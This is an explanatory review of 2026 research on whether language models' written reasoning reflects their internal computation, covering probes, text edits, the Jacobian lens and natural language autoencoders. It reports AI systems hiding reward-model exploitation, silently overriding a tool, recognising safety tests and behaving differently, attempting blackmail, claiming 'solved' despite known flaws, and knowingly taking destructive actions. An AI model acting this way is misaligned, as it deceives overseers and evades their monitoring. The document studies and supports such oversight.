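In one of the paper's examples, the correct value appears in the text one step before the measure detects it. Qwen2.5-14B has to find the smallest value of an expression. At step 2 it derives a lower bound of 16, but the measured probability of the correct answer is still 0.00. The probability reaches 1.00 at the next step, where the model writes that the minimum is therefore 16. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the lens may register commitment to the answer token rather than knowledge of the solution.

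It's hard to tell how many of the confabulated steps follow a decision. In a subset of 1,704 such steps, the average probability of the correct answer was 0.851 and the model's committed answer never changed, which supports the researchers' interpretation. However, an estimated 85.4% of confabulated steps came from reasoning in which the model committed at most one step before the text gave the answer, which leaves little room for a long stretch of redundant text in between. In some of these cases, the correct answer may never have appeared in a form that the text search recognised. The 58.0% is therefore the share of mismatches with a flat score, and the share written after a decision may be smaller.

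Agreement also varied in ways that are hard to attribute to reasoning. On one set of knowledge questions, it was 89.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, 19.3% for the 14B version and 89.7% for the 32B version. Differences in how the models format their answers could cause this variation.

A stricter definition of settled text leaves out many decisions. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studied agents that choose to move left, right, up or down. It looked for the first concluding sentence that names the agent's eventual move and is not followed by a sentence about a different move. Only 753 of 1,276 decisions had such a sentence. In the other 41%, the text had no clear moment of decision to compare with the model's internal one.

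### Performative reasoning on easy and hard questions

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, replaced the text search with a language model that reads the reasoning so far and names an answer only if the text gives a definite one. They compared this monitor with two other ways of predicting the final answer: a probe on the reasoning model's internal states, and forced answering, which cuts the reasoning off and makes the model choose an option immediately. They mainly tested DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion).

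They call reasoning performative when the model is already confident in its answer but keeps writing as though it were still working it out. On MMLU-Redux, whose exam questions mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, while the monitor reached similar accuracy later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

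The researchers measured this by comparing how quickly the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose as the reasoning went on. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference between the two slopes was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, a much smaller drop. A difference near zero means that the two accuracies rise at about the same rate, though the probe can still be more accurate than the monitor by a constant amount.

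Two of DeepSeek-R1's answers illustrate the contrast. On a question about the term "New World Order", the probe gave one option a probability of more than 90% from the first step, but the model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On a question about Python 3, the probe at first favoured an answer that would have been right in Python 2. At step 38 the model wrote about the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed.

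Signs of doubt in the text give some information about shifts in the probe's prediction, but less than the paper's abstract suggests. In 215 of 522 answers to the easier questions, the probe's confidence in DeepSeek-R1's final answer never fell below 90%. The model backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realisation at 2.0% of the steps in these answers and at 4.5% of the steps in the others. Boppana and colleagues write in the abstract that such moments occur "almost exclusively" in answers with large shifts in the probe's prediction, but a twofold difference does not support so strong a claim. They also found no consistent order between these moments and the shifts. In DeepSeek-R1, reconsiderations tended to follow a shift on the easier questions, but not on the harder ones. In GPT-OSS, they seemed to come before it.

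### Being able to answer and having settled

A model that gives the right answer when interrupted may not have settled on it. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) distinguishes the probability that the model would be right if it stopped now from the probability that it will be right if it continues. A probe that predicts the final outcome estimates the second probability. It can succeed because the text so far makes the outcome predictable, even if the model would answer differently when interrupted. Combining a probe with forced answers, as Boppana and colleagues did, gives some protection against confusing the two probabilities.

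*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* studied written addition by interrupting the reasoning and forcing an answer, and it counted a model as settled only from the point after which every forced answer was correct. Models could often give the right sum straight from the prompt, but this ability declined as the reasoning went on, and they met the strict standard only near the end. Interrupting a calculation halfway may itself cause some of the wrong answers, for instance if the model gives a running total. Even so, a correct answer at the start is weak evidence that the rest of the text doesn't contribute to the final answer.

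Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the single sentence that most increases a model's confidence in its forced answer. In gpt-oss-20b, on competition maths problems, the largest increase was a median of 4.6 times the second largest, so the answer usually became firm quite suddenly. The largest increase came after 43% to 68% of the reasoning in gpt-oss-20b, depending on the benchmark, but after only 13% to 23% in Gemma 4. The researchers excluded problems the model could solve without reasoning, so easy recall doesn't explain Gemma's early commitment.

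### Cutting and replacing the text

Interrupting a model shows when it can produce its answer, but researchers have to remove or change a particular part of the text to find out if the answer depends on it. Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on harder maths problems by adding or subtracting up to 5. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the decisive sentence, the final answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. With half of the numbers changed, the figures were 27% for changes before the sentence and 72% for changes after it.

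The earlier text clearly matters more, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. When the researchers changed text before the decisive sentence, they also removed everything after it, so the model had no later text to recover from. When they changed text after that sentence, they left all the earlier reasoning intact. Changing half of the later numbers still altered the answer in 28% of runs, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the later steps as having "little to no influence".

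Lanham and colleagues had introduced several of these tests in 2023, using a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut the reasoning short after each sentence and asked for an answer. On three sets, mostly of school science questions, the full reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On algebra word problems, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time. The tasks ranked in nearly the same order when the researchers inserted a mistake and let the model continue. Answers to a set of logic questions were the second most sensitive to cutting, even though reasoning raised accuracy on them by only about 1 percentage point, which shows that an answer can depend on reasoning that does little to improve it.

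Li and colleagues used both kinds of test on their confabulated steps. They cut the reasoning off at a confabulated step, asked for an answer, and compared the accuracy with that from cutting the same reasoning at another step. Cutting at the confabulated step gave accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting at a random step, and 2.8 points higher than cutting one or two steps away. However, they had chosen the confabulated step at which the correct answer was most probable, so the comparison favoured that step from the start. The advantage over a nearby cut was 8.0 points on logical deduction puzzles, but it disappeared on competition maths and graduate-level science.

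Their other test replaced one step with text of the same length from a different problem and kept the rest of the reasoning. Replacing a confabulated step lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, while replacing a nearby or random step lowered it by about 2 points. Confabulated steps seem to matter less than others, but replacing any single step rarely had much effect. On PrOntoQA, a set of artificial logic problems, replacing a confabulated step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points, so the models were evidently using these steps there.

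Small effects from single edits are hard to interpret because reasoning text often repeats itself. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) deleted or replaced individual steps and found that models could recover the right answer from the remaining ones, even when the step was important. If a model writes "5 + 8 = 13" twice, deleting either copy may change nothing, even if the model would fail with both deleted. Edited text may also be unlike anything the model would write. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, compared hand edits with resampling, in which the model writes many continuations and the researcher selects those with the desired property. In decision-making tasks, hand edits had small and unstable effects compared with resampling.

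### How an edit changes the model's use of a step

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) show in *Schrödinger's CoT* that editing a model's written reasoning can change how much the model depends on it, which is what the edit is supposed to measure. They studied GPT-OSS-20B as it added three-digit numbers in writing. For 111 + 435, the model adds 400, 30 and 5 in turn and writes the running totals 511, 541 and 546.

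The researchers changed a digit in one of these numbers, so that the second sum might begin "611 + 30" instead of "511 + 30". The model should continue with 641 if it relies on the written number, or 541 if it gets the total from elsewhere. Across five reasoning steps, it gave the result that followed from the edit an average of 39.3% of the time. Even when it only had to copy the final sum into its last sentence, it copied the edited number about half the time and otherwise wrote the original.

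When the model could continue freely after an edit introduced an error, it explicitly corrected the error in 73.3% of a hand-labelled sample of 60 continuations and carried it through to a wrong answer in 3.3%. In the rest, it reached the correct answer either by adding a step that explained the error away or by giving an answer that didn't follow from its written steps.

A model could rely on each written number in ordinary runs but stop relying on it when it looks wrong, so these results do not establish that much of the written working goes unused. Kang and colleagues tested this possibility on the second sum by patching the state at the edited number, one layer at a time. Patches in layers 5 to 19 mostly produced the result that followed from the edit, while earlier and later patches mostly left the original result in place. Late patches may fail because the model has already copied the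 information elsewhere, but the failure of early patches suggests that the model uses its first few layers to detect the problem and then avoids the edited number.

To control where the model attended, they then recorded attention patterns from 20 other, unedited additions and imposed them on the runs with an edited second sum.

| Attention during the edited run | Result follows the edit |
|---|---|
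| Free to adapt | 21.1% |
| Fixed to patterns from runs without edits | 73.3% |
| Fixed to patterns from runs with edits | 14.7% |

The bottom row is an important control, showing that fixing attention doesn't by itself make the model follow an edit. The model probably uses the written number in this step normally, but shifts its attention away when the number is wrong. If so, an ordinary text edit would greatly underestimate how much the model depends on the number. The 73.3% doesn't directly measure normal behaviour either, because the imposed patterns prevent the model from shifting its attention in response to the text. The effect was also weaker at most other steps.

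The shift in attention looks like the result of a check, but the experiment doesn't show what the model compares. The edited 611 comes right after a correct 511, so a model could detect the error by comparing the two printed numbers, as the consistency heads do in Jane's problem. Changing both numbers to 611 would remove that cue. If the model still shifted its attention away, it probably computed 111 + 400 itself.

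### Substituting the premises

A written step can influence the answer without depending on the facts it cites. *Interventional Grounding Audits* (Nakamura, 2026) tests for this by changing a premise in the prompt, running the model again and comparing the conclusions of its written steps. The method needs no access to the model's internal states. Nakamura applied it to GPT-4o on 50 PrOntoQA problems, which use invented categories and each come with a complete proof.

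Suppose the premises are "Alex is a wumpus" and "Every wumpus is a tumpus", and the model writes "Alex is a tumpus". Replacing "tumpus" with the new word "glumpus" throughout the premises should change the step to "Alex is a glumpus". The test detected all 150 dependencies of this kind, where the premise supplies the category in the conclusion. Over all dependencies in the proofs, it had an F1 (a score that penalises both misses and false alarms) of 0.806, compared with 0.343 for a method based only on agreement between repeated runs. Most of the false alarms came from random variation in the model's output, which repeating each run would reduce.

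Nakamura also reports that 66% of the correctly solved problems contained at least one step that didn't change with a premise it should depend on, and calls this "right answer, wrong reasoning". The figure is not evidence that GPT-4o reasoned wrongly in two thirds of its solutions, because all 33 of these problems involve premises that introduce an individual, which Nakamura describes as a known blind spot of the test. For example, the test replaces "wumpus" with "glumpus" in both "Alex is a wumpus" and "Every wumpus is a tumpus". The correct conclusion is still "Alex is a tumpus", so a perfect reasoner would also show no change. An earlier version of the paper gave 28%, before Nakamura corrected errors in generating the substitutions and in matching the model's steps to the proofs.

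Changing the numbers in a problem can also leave the sum the same. If a researcher changes Jane's 5 and 8 apples to 6 and 7, a model that adds correctly will still write 13. Changing them to 5 and 7 is a better test, because the sum should become 12. Changing only one of the premises about Alex would similarly break the proof, and Nakamura found that adding tests of this kind detected more dependencies. A changed sentence would show that the text depends on the problem, but the researcher would still need to edit the written 12 to find out whether the verdict depends on that sentence.

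### Explanations written after the answer

When a model explains an answer it has already given, the explanation can't have contributed to that answer. The model could draw on the same internal information that produced the answer, or it could generate a plausible reason from the answer alone. In Eftekharizadeh's experiment, a hint that an expert endorsed a wrong option raised the share of answers naming that option by 64 to 68 percentage points in three of the four models tested. When asked why they had chosen it, three of the four credited the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth in 6.4%.

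These omissions show that the explanations are incomplete, but not how the models produced them. A model might use its information about the hint while writing the explanation and still never mention the hint. Eftekharizadeh therefore set a standard for internal evidence, with a different control for each type of claim:

- If a few components seem responsible for the explanation, they must matter more than other components of the same kind, depth and general importance.
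- If copying a state from the answering run changes the explanation, a state from a run with a different hint must have a different effect.
- If changing a direction that represents the hint changes the explanation, it must do more than the scrambled-label direction described earlier.

The last control, which used directions fitted to scrambled labels, made the greatest difference. In one model, a direction predicted almost perfectly (R² = 0.95) which option the hint named. In all three repetitions, changing that direction affected the explanation more than changing a random direction with similar geometry. But the directions fitted to scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of the same effect, so most of it had nothing to do with which option the hint named. Without this control, the result would have counted, by the usual standard, as evidence that the explanation uses the hint.

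None of the three models in the main analysis met the standard. A fourth met it on one measure, although the edits in that comparison differed in size. The results therefore leave open whether the explanations use the hint. For Jane's problem, the standard would apply to a model that rejects a solution and then explains that 5 + 8 is 13. Copying in the state from a run where the model had worked out a different sum should shift the explanation toward that sum.

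### The same answer through different steps

If written reasoning directly recorded how a model solves a problem, one might expect it to be similar when the same question is asked in another language. In *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026) tested six models on three benchmarks in seven languages. They kept only pairs in which both answers were correct and scored how closely the reasoning matched, as a whole and step by step.

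Whole-response similarity was high, at 0.770 to 0.857. Similarity between individual steps was only 0.502 to 0.629, and agreement in their order was 0.307 to 0.470. These scores use different scales, so the researchers put more weight on rankings. Between 52.1% and 67.3% of the pairs in the top quarter for whole-response similarity fell outside the top quarter for step similarity. Bilingual readers who judged 120 pairs also agreed more with the step scores than with the whole-response scores.

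The steps would also vary somewhat within a single language. As a control, the researchers reworded questions in English and compared the responses to the two versions. For 272 of 337 questions, the steps in the two English responses were more similar to each other than the steps in an English response were to those in other languages. Changing the language therefore has an effect beyond that of rewording.

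Sun and colleagues make no claim about the models' internal computation, and their results don't show that any of the text is unfaithful. A model could solve a problem differently in each language and describe both methods accurately. But if it used the same internal procedure in both languages, two accounts with different steps could not both be complete records of it. Activation patching between the two runs could help determine whether the procedure is the same, for example by testing whether an intermediate result from the English run can replace its counterpart in the Chinese one. Matching final answers, or even a high overall similarity between the texts, can't establish this.

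### Text that helps without reporting the decision

Someone who relies on written reasoning can reply that it can help the model even if it doesn't mark the moment of decision. A step can store an intermediate result, restate a condition or give the model another forward pass. Li and colleagues use "confabulated" only as a label for a timing pattern and don't claim that the steps have no computational role.

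One of their benchmarks, ProsQA, is good evidence for this reply, because models needed the written reasoning there even though the timing measure matched it poorly. ProsQA asks models to find paths through networks of invented facts. The models that were also tested without written reasoning got almost none of these questions right without it and more than 94% right with it. Yet agreement between commitment and text was at most 36.5% for any of the nine models. Across all the benchmarks, agreement tended to be lower where reasoning helped more (correlation −0.42), but this trend disappears when ProsQA is left out.

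Even text with no relevant content can help a model answer correctly. Lanham and colleagues found no gain in accuracy when they replaced the reasoning with rows of dots in 2023, but later work on newer models did. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda tested 13 models on three artificial tasks and found that meaningless filler raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points, though not in every model (*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, 2026). With filler, Claude Opus 4.5 could also satisfy a hidden arithmetic condition without becoming less accurate on its main task. Extra tokens can therefore support computation that the text does not show.

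This reply supports the text's usefulness but also limits what a reader can infer from it. In the cosine problem that Lindsey and colleagues traced, Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from the user's suggested answer to an intermediate value of 0.8. Editing the written 0.8 might well have changed the model's answer, but that test would not have shown where the number came from.

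## Reading unspoken reasoning in production models

A model's written working may not show where a number came from, so developers also look for reasoning the model doesn't write down. Attribution graphs can find some of it, but they are slow to read. In 2026 Anthropic published two quicker methods and applied them to its own commercial models. The Jacobian lens lists the words that an internal state makes the model more likely to say, and natural language autoencoders describe the state in sentences.

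### From a small change to a list of words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) published in July, introduced the Jacobian lens. Suppose a researcher slightly changes the residual stream after one layer at one token. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final state at that token and at later ones. For very small changes, the effect is proportional to the change, and a grid of numbers called the Jacobian matrix holds the proportions. Gurnee and colleagues computed this matrix at many positions in 1,000 texts and averaged the results for each layer ℓ:

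J_ℓ = average of (change in final state / change in state after layer ℓ)

To read a state h_ℓ, they multiply it by this average and apply the model's usual output step:

word probabilities at layer ℓ = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Without J_ℓ, this is the formula for the logit lens. The averaging matters because the matrix for a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to mention a concept with how it uses that concept in that prompt. After averaging, a word ranks high if such a state usually makes the model more likely to say it, immediately or later. In the same paper, the tuned lens tended to show the final answer early and miss the steps before it.

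In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting that "hung crookedly on the wall". They applied the lens in the middle of the word "crookedly", which has nothing to do with numbers. The words "arithmetic" and "math" appeared in earlier layers, followed by "nine" and, in later layers, "seven". These are the two results of the calculation, in the right order, and the model wrote neither. In the last few layers, the lens gave the rest of the word "crookedly". When the prompt didn't tell the model to think about a calculation or an object, the target word almost never appeared.

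A longer calculation gave a similar sequence. When Claude Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lens's ranking in that order, and the model answered 49. Activation patching showed that each number affected the answer in the same layers where it topped the ranking.

### What a swap adds to a readout

Like other readouts, the lens doesn't show whether the model uses the information the lens finds. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping words in the model's internal state. Each word has its own direction in the residual stream. They measured how much of the state lay along two of these directions, then exchanged the two amounts and left the rest of the state unchanged.

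When researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" ranked high in the readout of its internal state just before the answer. They swapped the "Soccer" direction for the "Rugby" direction, and the model reported that it had thought of rugby. The model's report therefore depended on this part of its state. But this is weak evidence of hidden reasoning, because the method defines each direction by its effect on what the model says. Strengthening the "Rugby" direction should make the model more likely to say "Rugby" even if it had not already chosen a sport.

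A swap is more informative when the predicted answer differs from the word the researchers inserted. Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The word "spider" appears in the lens at intermediate layers, though it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer to 6. Across 50 prompts with a similar unstated step, swaps produced the predicted answer in 54% of trials in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

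To test whether the "spider" direction simply contains some of the direction for "8", Gurnee and colleagues swapped the answers themselves. Swapping the unstated step took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, so the model seems to use the animal before it has worked out the number of legs.

The researchers also built a representation of each unstated step without using the lens, then split it into the part that the lens directions could express and the remainder. The first part held only about 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when they kept the first part fixed. The lens therefore captures a small part of the model's state that has a large effect on this kind of reasoning.

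Swapping works less well for numbers. Gurnee and colleagues swapped countries, months, animals and number words in prompts that asked about them. They got the predicted answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap, but number words did poorly. The model may calculate with small numbers in some other way, or represent them in directions that don't match the words. Swapping a silent 13 for 16 in Jane's problem could therefore fail even if the model relied on its own sum.

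### Finding an anomaly outside the lens

Another experiment bears directly on whether a model checks its input. Researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish, then replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's states while it processed the question.

| Task | Ordinary answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
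| Continue the passage | Continues in Spanish | Continues in Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Yes | Yes |

For the last task, the researchers had inserted a French sentence. The model still noticed it after the swap, so it must have detected the change of language without relying on the swapped word. Yet "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all four tasks. The results were similar across eight passages.

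The model can evidently carry out a check outside the part of its state that the lens displays, and a relevant word can appear in that part even when the verdict doesn't depend on it. Gurnee and colleagues also give an example where the lens picks up a bug in code that the model is reading. This example alone doesn't show whether the model worked out what the code does or reacted to something that looks unusual.

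The lens also lists words without showing how they relate. If "13", "16" and "wrong" all ranked high while a model read Jane's solution, the model might have compared its own 13 with the printed 16, or something else about the solution might have made "wrong" rank high. Concepts that take more than one token are even harder to read. For example, "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, appears as two separate words.

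### Objections and corrections to the lens

*J-Space* (2026), a sceptical article on the Hugging Face website, asks what is new, since Anthropic had already traced hidden multi-step reasoning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One answer is that the lens takes less computation. Once researchers have computed the averages, it needs only one matrix multiplication per layer, whereas an attribution graph needs a substitute model and a separate analysis for each prompt.

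The paper's title refers to a theory in which the brain makes information conscious by broadcasting it to many specialised processes. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe several close similarities between the lens directions and the human workspace. Their questions also led Anthropic to revise its report before publication. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge an important difference from the brain, whose broadcast depends on feedback loops that a forward pass lacks. They take no position on whether the model has experiences. The accuracy of a readout doesn't depend on the answer, and the swaps are better evidence of that accuracy than the analogy with the brain is.

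The lens is also noisy and mostly uninterpretable in about the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues couldn't tell whether those layers lack such content or the lens fails to read it. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) later reported in *Circuits Updates* that the lens itself is faulty, because some token positions contribute very noisy values that corrupt the average. Their J++ lens groups similar states, computes a separate Jacobian for each group and learns how much weight to give each one. In practice, the weighting mostly discards groups that produce poor readouts.

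The J++ lens also traces effects back through the layers differently, using a method from an earlier revision called the R-lens, and then filters out spurious words. In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens. They present this work as preliminary, but it is still a good reason not to treat a word's absence from the original lens's output as evidence that the model never represented the concept. The filtered output also needs careful interpretation, because a list that makes more sense to a reader isn't necessarily a more complete record of the model's state.

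### Describing a state in sentences

A natural language autoencoder replaces the list of words with a paragraph. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a single internal state and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recover the state. Training reduces the average error:

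error = average of ‖original state − reconstructed state‖²

Reinforcement learning trains the verbaliser by rewarding closer reconstructions more highly. After training, the reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the states.

This reward doesn't require the description to be true. If a passage concerns a Korean dynasty, naming a particular king may help the reconstructor produce a state about that dynasty, even if the passage never mentions him. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many such false claims, at a rate that stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more often true. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for repeated themes.

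These checks cover claims about the text, which can be compared with the text itself, but there is no equivalent source for checking a claim such as "the model suspects a trick". Such claims are also harder to trust because the verbaliser first learns from summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers had asked to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. A description may therefore sound like a report of thoughts partly because the verbaliser's first training examples did.

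Researchers can use the reconstructor to test a description's effect on the model. In one experiment, the system prompt said that even numbers would earn a reward, but the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, reconstructed both versions, and added the difference to the model's state. This made the model give odd numbers more often than adding a random vector did. As in the spider example, the edit didn't include the resulting answer, so the description had captured something that influences the choice.

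Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the method on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku whose developers had trained it to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. AI agents equipped with the autoencoder could identify this hidden motive without access to the training data. However, the verbaliser had started as a copy of the same altered model, so some of what it wrote could have come from its own knowledge rather than from the state it was describing. The results also depended on the layer. Descriptions from an autoencoder for a later layer included particular biases but not the idea that they were biases of the scoring system.

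### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the autoencoders before releasing Opus 4.6 and checked their results with other methods. In one case, a user gave the model an arithmetic problem and told it to use a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict.

The descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 had worked out 491 before it called the tool, then used that answer instead of the tool's result. An attribution graph supported this. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem. When it wrote its reply, it attended more strongly to its own earlier answer than to the tool's.

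This case closely resembles Jane's problem, but in a production model. The four small models in that study seemed to compute their own sum too late to compare it with the printed one, whereas Opus 4.6 had its result in time to override a wrong number. The graph doesn't show that it compared the two, because the stronger signal could have determined the answer without any part of the model detecting that they differed. The evidence for a comparison comes from the descriptions, which referred to an incorrect result only at the token where the model gave its answer.

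Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to Opus 4.6 in a similar scenario. The lens showed "secret" immediately after the tool's wrong output, and "hiding" before the tool had returned anything. They attribute "hiding" to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private. A word that suggests an intention to deceive can therefore come from the model's instructions.

In the audit's best-corroborated case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another foreign language to a prompt written entirely in English. In one conversation, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply and before the word "vodka", the only obvious cue. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The descriptions led them to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original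 language. They later found such examples in the training data, which the verbaliser could not have influenced.

### Suspecting a test without mentioning it

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer after it learns that he plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one response, Opus 4.6 refused and did not mention a test in its written reasoning, but a description of its internal state included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

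Nobody can directly observe what a model believes about its situation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether their measure changed when it should. They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if the description of any of those tokens referred to an evaluation. Two of 50 ordinary coding conversations met this standard, and both were about designing evaluations. The share of responses counted as aware exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven in which no response mentioned a test in writing.

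Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it the same in all 11 evaluations, though several of the differences could be noise. Adding a direction that represents being tested raised the rate, and subtracting it lowered the rate.

These results fit the researchers' conclusion that the method can detect unspoken awareness, but each has a weakness. A state produced by an exam question contains information about the exam format, from which the verbaliser could infer that this is an evaluation even if the model had not. Making the prompt more realistic would also remove that cue. Adding the direction shows that the verbaliser can report awareness that researchers have added, but not that ordinary states contain it. The measure also misses cases. On the blackmail test, it detected awareness less often than it appeared in the written reasoning, partly because the measure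 sampled so few tokens.

It is stronger evidence if altering the same kind of state changes the model's behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with Sonnet 4.5 in the blackmail scenario by removing the lens directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". The share of responses in which the model's reasoning described the situation as a test fell from 71% to 3%, and the number in which it attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 of 180. They mainly compared these results with unaltered runs, so it is unclear how much of the change came from removing that many directions at once. The model still refused in most responses, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

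### Why developers want internal readings now

Written reasoning has been the easiest place to look for unwanted plans, and developers expect it to become less informative. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Lindsey also cited an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

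Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest Jacobian lens directions at each token while Sonnet 4.5 solved school maths problems. Its accuracy fell much less when it could write out its working than when it had to answer immediately. This suggests that a model depends less on holding intermediate results internally when it writes them down. If newer models write down fewer intermediate results, more of the evidence about how they reached an answer will be in their internal states.

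Developers also want to explain misconduct after it happens. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that internal readings indicated it was aware at the time that the actions were transgressive. This resembles the engineering problems in which models described a flaw and still reported "solved", but here the evidence that the model recognised the problem comes from its internal states. A developer who knows this would investigate why the model continued, rather than try to teach it to notice the problem.

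### Usefulness or understanding

Researchers disagree about how to judge these methods. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up the goal of reverse-engineering whole networks. The team now chooses a problem that matters for safety, finds a task that measures progress on it, and uses the simplest method that works.

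Their main example is an audit of Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Subtracting a single direction representing that recognition revealed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. This result didn't require a full account of the model. They also describe their own work on sparse autoencoders, where they spent months improving technical scores without learning whether the features were useful. They then tested a prediction that classifiers built on these features would cope better with unfamiliar data, and found it was mostly false.

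Anthropic's team has made a similar shift. Lindsey writes that the team once aimed mainly to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, and that it now puts more weight on work likely to help safety within 18 months.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that judging interpretability against simpler methods favours whatever improves a score over what produces understanding. It says natural language autoencoders fail by both standards, because nobody can trace which part of a state led to a description, and the verbaliser may invent the thoughts a monitor is looking for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede both points about the method. The case of the Russian replies is a fair counterexample to the charge that the method isn't useful, since its descriptions helped find a real fault in the training data.

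A usefulness test can show whether a model checks its input only if it includes the right cases. A monitor that responds only to mismatched numbers would pass any test without solutions like the one that prints 16 twice, and someone has to suspect that shortcut before adding them. Studying the mechanism is one of the best ways to find out which shortcuts to suspect, and it doesn't require understanding the whole network. Bertolazzi and colleagues, for example, learned a lot about four models by studying a few attention heads.

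### What outsiders can't check

Both of Anthropic's methods need a model's internal states, which the company doesn't release for its Claude models. Outside researchers can read the published examples, but they can't apply the lens to the same conversation, try another layer or find out how often the readings make no sense. They also can't inspect the training examples that explained the Russian replies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues redacted the system prompt in the rigged-tool case, and they note that their experiment with odd and even numbers doesn't seem to replicate through the public version of Opus 4.6.

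The methods are easier to test. Anthropic released code and trained autoencoders for open models, Ayonrinde and Lindsey released their improved lenses, and Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring models' internals, hosts versions of all these tools. Researchers can try them on open models with planted mechanisms, or on Jane's problem. Good results would make a reading of Claude more credible but wouldn't confirm any particular reading.

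Outsiders can also test a reading's predictions about behaviour. If Opus 4.6 overrides a faulty tool because it has already worked out the answer, it should do so for sums it can solve silently and accept the tool's wrong result for sums it can't. Anyone with access to the model could vary the difficulty and see whether it starts accepting the wrong results when the sums become too hard to solve silently.
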